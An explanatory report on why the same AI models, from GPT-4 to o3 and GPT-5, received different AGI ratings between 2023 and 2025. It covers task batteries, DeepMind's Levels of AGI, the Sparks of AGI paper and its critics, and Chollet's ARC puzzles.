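# Why the same AI models received different AGI ratings, 2023 to 2025

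## AGI, task batteries and the models being ranked

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with the breadth and competence of a human mind. Researchers have never agreed on a test for it, and between 2023 and 2025 they rated the same AI models very differently. For example, when the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, a group at Microsoft Research described it that month as an early, incomplete version of AGI. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave the same 2023 model 27%, on a scale where 100% is AGI. The two groups had used different tasks and different rules for turning the results into a judgement.

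The term AGI has been defined in different ways, which leaves room for different ratings. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do the thinking in almost any military or industrial operation. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title, and that book emphasizes a system's ability to learn to solve problems that its builders did not foresee. By September 2026 the meaning had drifted so far that, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who accepts the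 earlier date, told Musser that how intelligent a system is and how general it is are separate questions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, for example, while the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate.

### The models

Four OpenAI models come up repeatedly in the ratings. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word and then trained further to follow instructions. It did much better on exams than the model behind the first ChatGPT, wrote better code, and could accept images as well as text. GPT-4o, from May 2024, handled text, images and sound in a single network, so people could talk with it aloud at roughly normal conversational speed. Both models start answering immediately and work through a problem in steps only if they write those steps in the reply.

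OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out working before it answers, most of it hidden from the user. It may try an approach, find an error and switch to another. Developers train this behaviour by giving a model many problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcing the working that leads to correct answers. Testers can choose how much working to pay for, and the score often rises with more of it. Burnell and colleagues list "thought generation" among the abilities worth evaluating and see substantial evidence of its value in AI systems, though they concede that thoughts are internal and may be hard or impossible to examine.

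GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each question. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it in this automatic mode. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, one of GPT-5's successors, on 3 September 2026 and said that it meaningfully approximates AGI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

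### What a task battery settles

A task battery is a set of tasks with pass marks and a scoring rule that turn results into a rating. Anyone who builds one has to choose which tasks to include, which people to compare the model with, where to set the pass marks, how to combine the scores, and under what conditions to run the model.

Test designers usually choose tasks according to what they think AGI is for. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which suggests testing models on a sample of jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, so they leave out specialised professional know-how and physical skill. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including understanding a film, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a language model without a body cannot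 do.

A raw score then needs a human baseline, a group of people to compare the model with. A chess program that beats 95% of all adults might lose to nearly everyone at a chess club. The tester must also set a pass mark, which could be the level of the group's median member, its top tenth or its best member. The result also depends on how the scores are combined, because a strength can offset a weakness in an average but not under a rule that every ability must pass. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that providers should report performance by category of task instead of as a single number, so that each organisation can reweight the results for its own use.

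Of the choices behind a headline score, readers are least likely to see the test conditions. These include the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model can remember, which tools it has and how it acts. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures searching instead if the system can search the internet. They favour testing the whole system, including its tools, but admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

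To see how much these choices matter, suppose that one system takes six tests, and each result gives the percentage of adults the system outperforms. Two research groups each build a battery from four of the six tests.

| Task | Adults outperformed | Battery A | Battery B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | 80% | included | |
| Write a news report | 75% | included | |
| Find the bug in a program | 70% | included | included |
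| Learn an unfamiliar card game | 15% | included | included |
| Spot what is missing from a picture | 30% | | included |
| Recall an instruction from last week | 5% | | included |

Both groups agree on every measurement and apply the same rule, that a system counts as AGI if it outperforms at least half of adults on more than half of the tasks. The system counts as AGI on battery A, where it passes three tasks out of four, but not on battery B, where it passes only one.

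The other choices can also change the result. If group A judged by the weakest task, the card game, the system would fail. If group A compared the system's debugging with that of working programmers, the 70% might drop to 40%, and the system would pass only two of the four tasks, not more than half. If group B let the system keep a file of notes, recall might rise from 5% to 60%, and the system would then be one task short of AGI.

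All of this depends on the system being uneven. Had it outperformed 60% of adults on everything, the selection of tasks would have made no difference. AI models are very uneven, and the usual word for this is "jagged": a jagged profile combines very strong performance on some abilities with very weak performance on others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on it. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread:

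z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Extreme z-scores are capped, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman result cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across tasks, so it is zero for a model that has the same z-score relative to people on every task.

The paper uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as its worked example. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to test-takers, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, a z-score of −1.02. These scores place the model in about the top 3% on one test and the bottom 16% on the other. Averaging them puts it half a standard deviation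 above the human average, while using only the lower score puts it one standard deviation below. The mathematics baseline consists of expert competitors, so the gap is, if anything, larger than the two scores suggest. Two tasks are too few to judge a whole model, and the paper presents the calculation as an illustration of its method. Gemini 3 Pro, the model's successor, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and the jaggedness index fell from 1.50 to 0.91.

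Wharton professor Ethan Mollick declined to say whether o3 and Gemini 2.5 were AGI because of the trouble with defining the term. He settled on "Jagged AGI" instead (quoted in Willison, April 2025).

### The Levels of AGI

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published the best-known attempt to put such disputes into a common language, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviews nine existing definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help count towards the generality requirement,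 but physical tasks do not.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
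| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | the protein-structure program AlphaFold | not yet achieved |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A model's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, which is a higher bar than all adults. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the level on "most" cognitive tasks, though it may perform far better on a few. *Levels of AGI* judged that in September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but still Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that require factual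 accuracy. It therefore rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI".

People who think AGI has arrived and people who don't can both cite the label "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues say that this first level fits the claim by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that AGI had already arrived. They also say that Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and that OpenAI's charter definition belongs higher still, at Exceptional. Some of the disagreement over GPT-4 is therefore about which level should count as AGI, and the grid makes that part clear.

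"Levels of AGI" cannot settle the remaining disagreements because its generality axis has no tasks on it, and it states that "we do not propose a benchmark in this paper". It leaves undecided which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. Its placements of systems in the grid are approximate for the same reason. Its definition of Competent AGI refers to most tasks, while its discussion of testing refers at one point to a majority and at another to what will probably be "a very high percentage", short of 100%. Two raters could therefore disagree about a model with uneven abilities solely because one requires it to pass 51% of tasks and the other 95%.

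Whether a model can do "most tasks" also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If coding counts as ten tasks and long-term memory as one, a system that codes superbly and remembers nothing from one day to the next passes ten out of eleven. Two people could accept every cell of the grid, look at identical results and still rate the same model differently. Until someone writes down the list of tasks, a rating is an informed estimate of how a model would do on a test that does not exist. *Levels of AGI* proposes a living test, to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do. It also notes that showing a system is below a level is much easier than showing it has reached one, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

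The grid has barely changed since. A September 2025 revision renamed the fourth level, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the old placements and the sentence saying that the paper does not propose a benchmark. In the January 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues described a system's AGI level as a floor of general capability that individual abilities can exceed.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind came closer to a task list. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe from the 2023 paper, named ten faculties that a general system should have: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They proposed testing a system on private tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same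 conditions, and plotting where the system falls in the human range for each faculty. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who should be easier to beat on specialist work than the skilled practitioners used in 2023. The breadth requirement also looks stricter than in 2023, because they hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

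The tasks were still missing. The paper profiles only three hypothetical systems and calls existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are public and a model may have been trained on the answers. A day later Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, invited outsiders to build tests for the five faculties with the poorest coverage: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest, on Google's data-science competition platform Kaggle, offered $200,000 in prizes and was open for a month.

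The 2023 terms have stayed in use without a task battery for applying them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Dafoe, use AGI to mean Competent AGI in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and they leave the details of which tasks and humans to measure models against outside the report's scope.

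## GPT-4 as early AGI: the case from broad demonstrations

Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an early AGI in their 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues, March 2023), citing the range of its successes as evidence. They gave the model many unrelated requests, in subjects from coding to law, rather than a fixed set of test tasks. For about six months they had used an early version of GPT-4 that worked only with text and that OpenAI had not yet tuned for public release.

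### What "early (yet still incomplete)" meant

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" takes its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, who described it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The paper's chapters roughly follow this list, with coding and mathematics as proxies for reasoning and abstraction, and games and the use of software tools as proxies for planning, problem solving and learning.

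The strongest form of the argument rests on GPT-4's breadth. Earlier AI systems did one or a few things that their engineers had chosen in advance. GPT-4 came close to human performance in mathematics, medicine, law, psychology and more, without special prompting, and it is hard to see how a collection of separate tricks could do that. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the paper making this argument, thinks the breadth of the training data explains it. In an interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he described a small experiment in which his team trained one neural network on systems of equations with three unknowns and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first network failed on systems with four unknowns, while the second could handle four and five, although Wikipedia had presumably taught it nothing useful about those particular problems. Bubeck's guess is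 that varied data push a network towards general principles, and that GPT-4's data were so varied that only intelligence could make sense of them. He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" and offered it as a hypothesis.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" limited its claim in ways that the headlines mostly left out. The Decoder quotes its statement that progress towards AGI does not mean that GPT-4 is perfect, comes close to doing everything a person can do, or has goals of its own. In the interview, Bubeck said GPT-4 fell short of full AGI because it remembered nothing between sessions and could not permanently learn a new concept without retraining. He said that a model with both abilities would qualify. He did not think it would need a body, and he called it unrealistic to demand that an AGI cope with every environment, since people don't either.

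"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" acknowledges that GPT-4 plans badly and does not learn from experience. The model therefore lacked at least two of the seven abilities in the 1994 definition of intelligence that the paper uses. Whether that makes it an incomplete AGI or not an AGI depends on how many abilities may be missing, and the paper sets no number.

Bubeck gave several reasons for avoiding standard benchmarks. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on, so the data might have included the test questions. Google had put a code into its BIG-bench suite so that testers could detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Many of the tasks that interested him also had no single right answer. For example, a film review that differs from the reference review may be worse or better. Finally, tests written for people don't check for abilities that every person has,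 such as remembering yesterday, so a model can pass them without those abilities.

He also said that the benchmarks were too easy, which is harder to accept because at least one ordinary test was neither easy nor contaminated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes results on problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-4 scored 26% on 80 medium problems and 7% on 45 hard ones, and OpenAI found none of those problems in the training data.

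### The demonstrations

Most of the experiments have no score. The researchers asked for something and judged what came back.

The best-known demonstration is a drawing of a unicorn. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers by typing out shapes and coordinates. The model's code produced an abstract but recognisable unicorn, with a horn, legs and a tail. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online. If he was right, a model that had only worked with text had combined what it knew about unicorns with what it knew about TikZ. According to a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times, the team then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to make the picture a unicorn again, which it did. The repair seems better evidence than the drawing, because GPT-4 had to work out from the code alone which part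 was missing.

The same article describes a puzzle about the physical world, in which the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 proposed arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on them, screen down and keyboard up, as a flat base for the next layer. This is a clever answer from a system that has never handled physical objects, but one example doesn't show how often GPT-4 would solve such puzzles.

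GPT-4 passed LeetCode's mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon interview it scored higher than every human user of the site. Bubeck himself called the obvious headline, that Amazon could hire GPT-4, a little misleading, because passing an interview doesn't show that the candidate will remember the job tomorrow. Interviews are also short, so the much lower scores on OpenAI's larger sample of LeetCode problems are probably a better guide to how reliably the model could code.

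One of the first mathematical requests was for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. GPT-4 wrote one that left Bubeck wondering what he was dealing with. The proof is more than two thousand years old and easy to find online, so only the verse was new. Bubeck also said the model solved Olympiad-level problems but made elementary-school mistakes when adding two numbers.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, including what they think about each other's thoughts. Bubeck mentioned a study that put ChatGPT at roughly the level of a seven-year-old, and said he could not tell GPT-4 from an adult. As an example, he said he had described an argument with his wife to GPT-4 and received detailed and thoughtful advice. This is weak evidence, because there is plenty of good advice about marital arguments in print. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave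 GPT-4 a score of zero for theory of mind.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 access to other software. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) recounts that when they asked it to arrange a dinner with three people on an evening when everyone was free, it looked up the user's calendar, emailed the guests, booked the dinner and sent the user the details. Bubeck said it could even use a tool he had just invented, given a plain English description. It was less flexible when a tool behaved unexpectedly. In one test, the researchers supplied functions that worked in reverse, and GPT-4 called them as if they worked normally.

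### Failures in planning and arithmetic

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" has a section on GPT-4's lack of planning, which it attributes to language models writing one word at a time with no chance to revise. Bubeck's favourite example starts from a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asks which single digit to change so that the total changes in a given way. A person would try different digits until one worked. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random, then made further mistakes in justifying its wrong answer. It also failed to write a poem whose last line used the words of the first in reverse order and still made sense, which requires thinking about the last line before writing the first.

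GPT-4 avoided many of these errors when it wrote out its working. On sums of two products, such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, the paper reports that asking for the intermediate steps raised accuracy to 100% for numbers up to 40 and to 90% for numbers up to 200. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in a word problem where a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. GPT-4 put the pen at $1.25 when it had to answer before explaining, and at the correct $0.25 when it explained first. This suggests that GPT-4 could often do the steps, but only by writing them in its reply. Reasoning models such as o3 later did this kind of working routinely, so these results are weaker evidence about the limits of language models in general than the paper supposed they might be.

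GPT-4 also invented facts. Asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it gave gate C2, but the restaurant was at B3. A second copy of the model could spot details that the first had made up in a summary by comparing it with the original text, but this did not help with errors about the outside world. Bubeck also said that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that no human knew how to prove. He thought such a proof would be an unambiguous demonstration, and later AI systems have proved such theorems.

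### The claim that AGI had already arrived

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a stronger version of the argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They wrote that the models of the day, including ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, and later computers improved on all of these, but it was already general because people could program it to do different things.

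Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford and a former research director at Google. He and Agüera y Arcas count five kinds of generality: topics, tasks, modalities (such as text, images and sound), languages and "instructability". Their argument rests mainly on instructability. Engineers choose in advance what a narrow system will do, even if they train it on several tasks at once. A language model will attempt whatever a user describes, including tasks its designers never thought of, and a few examples in the prompt may be enough to teach it a new one. Norvig and Agüera y Arcas therefore see a real break between narrow and general systems, and treat later progress as improvement on a "multidimensional scorecard".

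If generality is a matter of kind rather than degree, a system's breadth alone makes it AGI, even if it makes mistakes. The authors say that fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues' Emerging tier accommodates this view.

The essay also claims that these models "perform competently" at nearly any information task that people can do, if someone can pose the task in ordinary language and measure the result. This is a much stronger claim than that they will attempt any task, and opponents can test it, though the essay does not specify how well a model must perform to count as competent. The essay attributes the reluctance to accept AGI to doubts about metrics, loyalty to rival theories, belief in human specialness, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the doubts about metrics bear on whether the claim is true.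 On these, the essay concedes that a model can pass a law or medical exam without being fit to practise, and that people tend to mistake fluent writing for intelligence.

Gary Marcus, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), placed the essay in a long line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed a summer would be enough to solve computer vision. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already replied to critics like him by asking whether a criticism is about what a system does or how it works. If a system passes a well-constructed test, they say, it does not matter that it lacks the explicit symbols Marcus thinks a robust AI would need.

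Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a newer version of the case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* commentary subtitled "The evidence is clear". They start from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation, and say that Turing would accept today's systems as intelligent. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers and think that current systems have met the first two. They conclude that artificial systems are now generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same. This matters because a system can be general in the Noema essay's sense and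 still be well below the level that most people mean by AGI.

Marcus replied to this one too, arguing in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not imply general intelligence, because a benchmark measures specific abilities under controlled conditions. In 2023 he had faulted a paper that mostly avoided benchmarks. The complaints are consistent, since in both cases he wants evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar situations.

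### Objections to the Sparks paper

A day after the Sparks paper came out, Marcus called its central claim silly because it was "entirely open to interpretation", and asked whether a calculator, Siri or the 1960s chatbot Eliza could also be an early, incomplete AGI. Instructability distinguishes GPT-4 from all three, since none of them will attempt a task just because someone describes it. But he is right about the wording. "Early" and "incomplete" set no level that GPT-4 had to reach, so it is hard to think of a test result that would have refuted the label. This objection to the AGI label does not count against the claim that GPT-4's abilities are broad.

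Others pointed to Microsoft's financial interest. The company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to the New York Times article, in which Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University described the paper as an example of companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, weakened their case by saying that they chose the phrase "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture other researchers' imagination. The financial interest is a reason to expect flattering examples, but it doesn't make any of them false. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, perhaps had the most to gain from calling GPT-4 an early AGI, but he said the same month that it was "definitely not an AGI".

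The secrecy around the model is more damaging to the case. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that was never released, and it said the public version was less powerful. The results could therefore be neither confirmed nor refuted, since a failure in the public version might not have occurred in Microsoft's. OpenAI had also disclosed nothing about the training data. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition.

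Bubeck argued against benchmarks on the grounds that GPT-4's training data was hidden, but this weakens his demonstrations just as much. He could be fairly sure that the model had not copied the unicorn drawing, but for most of the other requests nobody outside OpenAI could check how close the model had come to something it had read. Emily Bender, a linguist who debated him in 2025, said that an extraordinary claim about understanding needs extraordinary evidence, and that companies must not hide the data that would help to verify it, as the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports. Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI, still held that benchmarks cannot show understanding and that people can judge it only by probing a system in conversation.

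Some evidence suggests that familiarity mattered. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) compared programming problems from before and after the end of GPT-4's training data. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5-Turbo solved any of the sampled problems from after that date. Unobserved differences between the old and new problems may have contributed, as the study acknowledges. But if familiarity is most of the explanation, part of GPT-4's breadth came from the range of material on the internet, which weakens the claim that it was an early form of AGI.

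Another complaint was that the examples were hand-picked. Sap noted that the paper's introduction describes its own approach as subjective and informal. A demonstration shows that a model can do something at least once, but "human-level" is a claim about how often it succeeds, and measuring that takes many versions of the same task.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran something like a systematic version of the egg puzzle. They gave the public GPT-4 600 problems in which it had to rearrange three to five coloured blocks into a given stack, told it the rules and checked every plan with a program. With one worked example to follow, GPT-4 solved 34% of them. Human volunteers did substantially better. The researchers then disguised the same kind of problem by renaming the actions and objects, which makes no difference to ordinary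 planning software. GPT-4's success rate fell to 4% when the new names were misleading words and to 2% when they were random. The researchers did not report human results on the disguised problems, which people would probably also find harder. They also observed that people who judge a plan by whether it sounds right, as the Microsoft researchers did with the eggs, tend to give it the benefit of the doubt.

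McCoy and colleagues looked for weaknesses differently. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They gave GPT-4 matched pairs of tasks that required applying the same kind of rule.

| Task | What differs | Accuracy, common version | Accuracy, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
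| Decode a cipher that shifts each letter | how likely the answer is as text | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | how likely the answer is as text | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | which variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | how likely the input is as text | 21% | 11% |

In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, then answered 30 again when there were 29, a number that appears less often in print. People can do all of these tasks, anyone can pose them in plain language, and the results are easy to measure. The tasks therefore fall within the range where Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said models perform competently, but GPT-4 did not perform them competently. This is the strongest objection to the claim of breadth because it applies beyond the one paper. If the tests that show a model's strengths were designed for people, even a wide selection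 of them will miss weaknesses that people don't share.

McCoy and colleagues say they have not found anything a language model is fundamentally unable to do. GPT-4 beat its predecessor on nearly every task, and it was considerably more accurate at decoding ciphers when asked to work step by step, though it still did better on likely sentences than unlikely ones. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had advised critics to wait a few weeks before making much of any new failure, because newer models were overcoming such failures so quickly. Waiting would not have helped anyone who relied on GPT-4 in 2023, because the model was poor at identifying its own weak spots. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had got wrong, on a scale from 1 to 10, it rated every one of them 1.

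## Not yet AGI: the case from unfamiliar puzzles

While Microsoft's researchers were calling GPT-4 an early AGI, the model was scoring close to zero on a set of coloured-grid puzzles, most of which a typical person can solve without practice. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had published the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued there that AI researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns to do something new, rather than how well it does tasks its developers had prepared it for.

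### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's main example is chess. In the 1970s many researchers believed that a machine would need nearly all of human reasoning to play it well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with a program that was useless for anything except similar board games, and its builders had learned very little about human thought. The researchers' mistake was to assume that machines would be like people. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A machine can get the same skill in ways that don't show what else it could learn.

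François Chollet describes two ways to give a machine skill at a task. Developers can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's did, or supply a huge amount of training data. To show how simple a system can be if it has enough data, he imagines a table that stores game situations with a good move for each. It responds to any new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. Given unlimited data, the table could play any video game very well. He saw something similar in OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which had trained on 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, less expert players found strategies that reliably defeated it.

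Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If we leave out the weights he gives to different tasks and training sequences, his formula is roughly:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system already knows about a task when it starts, and experience is what it learns about the task from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what practice could have shown. Suppose two people learn a card game unlike any they have played before and reach the same standard, one after three hands and the other after three hundred. By this measure the first is more intelligent, although anyone who watched only the final hand would rate them equal.

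Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system. His practical alternative is a test that keeps priors and experience small and similar for everyone who takes it, so his puzzles contain no words or facts. A model trained on most of the internet would have an enormous advantage over a person on a history test, but its training should help much less with puzzles about coloured squares. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which is close to what people have from birth: that objects hold together and persist, that some things act with a purpose, how to count and compare small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry.

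Efficient learning may not cover everything people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Chollet's own guidelines ask test designers for evidence on this point, by establishing statistically how well an intelligence test predicts success at real tasks.

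### One puzzle, step by step

Chollet's collection, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later became ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which the same rule turns the input into the output. The solver then has to draw the output for a new input. In one published example, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. The simplified version below uses R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells.

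```
Example 1, input       Example 1, output
. . . . . . .          . . . . . . .
. R R . . B B          . . . R R B B
. R R . . B B          . . . R R B B
. . . . . . .          . . . . . . .
```

Example 2, input       Example 2, output
. R R .                . . . .
. . . .                . . . .
. . . .                . . . .
. . . .                . R R .
. B B .                . B B .
. B B .                . B B .

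Test input
. . . . . . . .
B B . . . . R .
B B . . . R R .
. . . . . . . .
```

The solver first has to see objects rather than 28 separate cells. In the first example, a blue block stays where it is and a red block moves two cells to the right. The rule "move red two cells to the right" fits this example but fails on the second, where red moves three cells down. Since the direction and the distance both change, something else in the grid must determine them, and the obvious candidate is the blue block. The solver can then guess that red moves towards blue and stops when they touch, which fits both examples.

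Neither example quite matches the test, where red has an uneven shape and starts to the right of blue. If the rule is correct, red keeps its shape and moves three cells left, until its lower row meets the blue block. Its upper row is then still one cell short of blue, and the solver has to leave that gap.

```
Test output
. . . . . . . .
B B . R . . . .
B B R R . . . .
. . . . . . . .
```

An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the 2019 rules give the solver three attempts. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, in ten colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, so solving one helps little with the next. Two or three examples are also far too few for the statistical learning that language models do in training. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not write a program for each.

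In each puzzle, a solver acquires a small skill, which it uses once or twice and then discards. *PotARCin* (2026) makes clear that "skill acquisition" in this setting means working out a rule within one puzzle, not learning over weeks or months. A perfect score would be little evidence of whether a system could learn a trade.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 preview

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, then scored about 32%. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 non-public puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

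Chollet published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and a yearly competition. He called the result a genuine breakthrough and said everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change.

In Chollet's account, an ordinary language model is a very large store of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt retrieves the program that fits it best, and the model applies it. This can produce great skill at anything that resembles the training data, but an unfamiliar puzzle needs a new program that combines old ones, and GPT-4 could not build one while answering. He thought that o3 built such programs by searching. It would generate many possible chains of reasoning, each in effect a program written in English, while a second model judged which were promising. The amount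 of text o3 produced is consistent with this, averaging about 335,000 tokens (word fragments) per puzzle even in the cheaper setting.

OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, and Chollet said he was speculating about the mechanism. His claim that bigger models of the old kind would never have matched o3's result has better support. The foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version of the test, that the newest models without a reasoning stage still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The best evidence that the puzzles measured more than skill at the puzzles themselves is also this difference between kinds of model. Scores rose sharply when reasoning models arrived, after barely moving during four years of ever larger language models.

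ARC-AGI-1 was not a pure test of adaptation. Years before o3, programs that tried one combination of grid operations after another had scored up to 50%. By the end of 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute solutions from the competition could score 81% on the private puzzles, though nobody considered that ensemble an AGI. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles.

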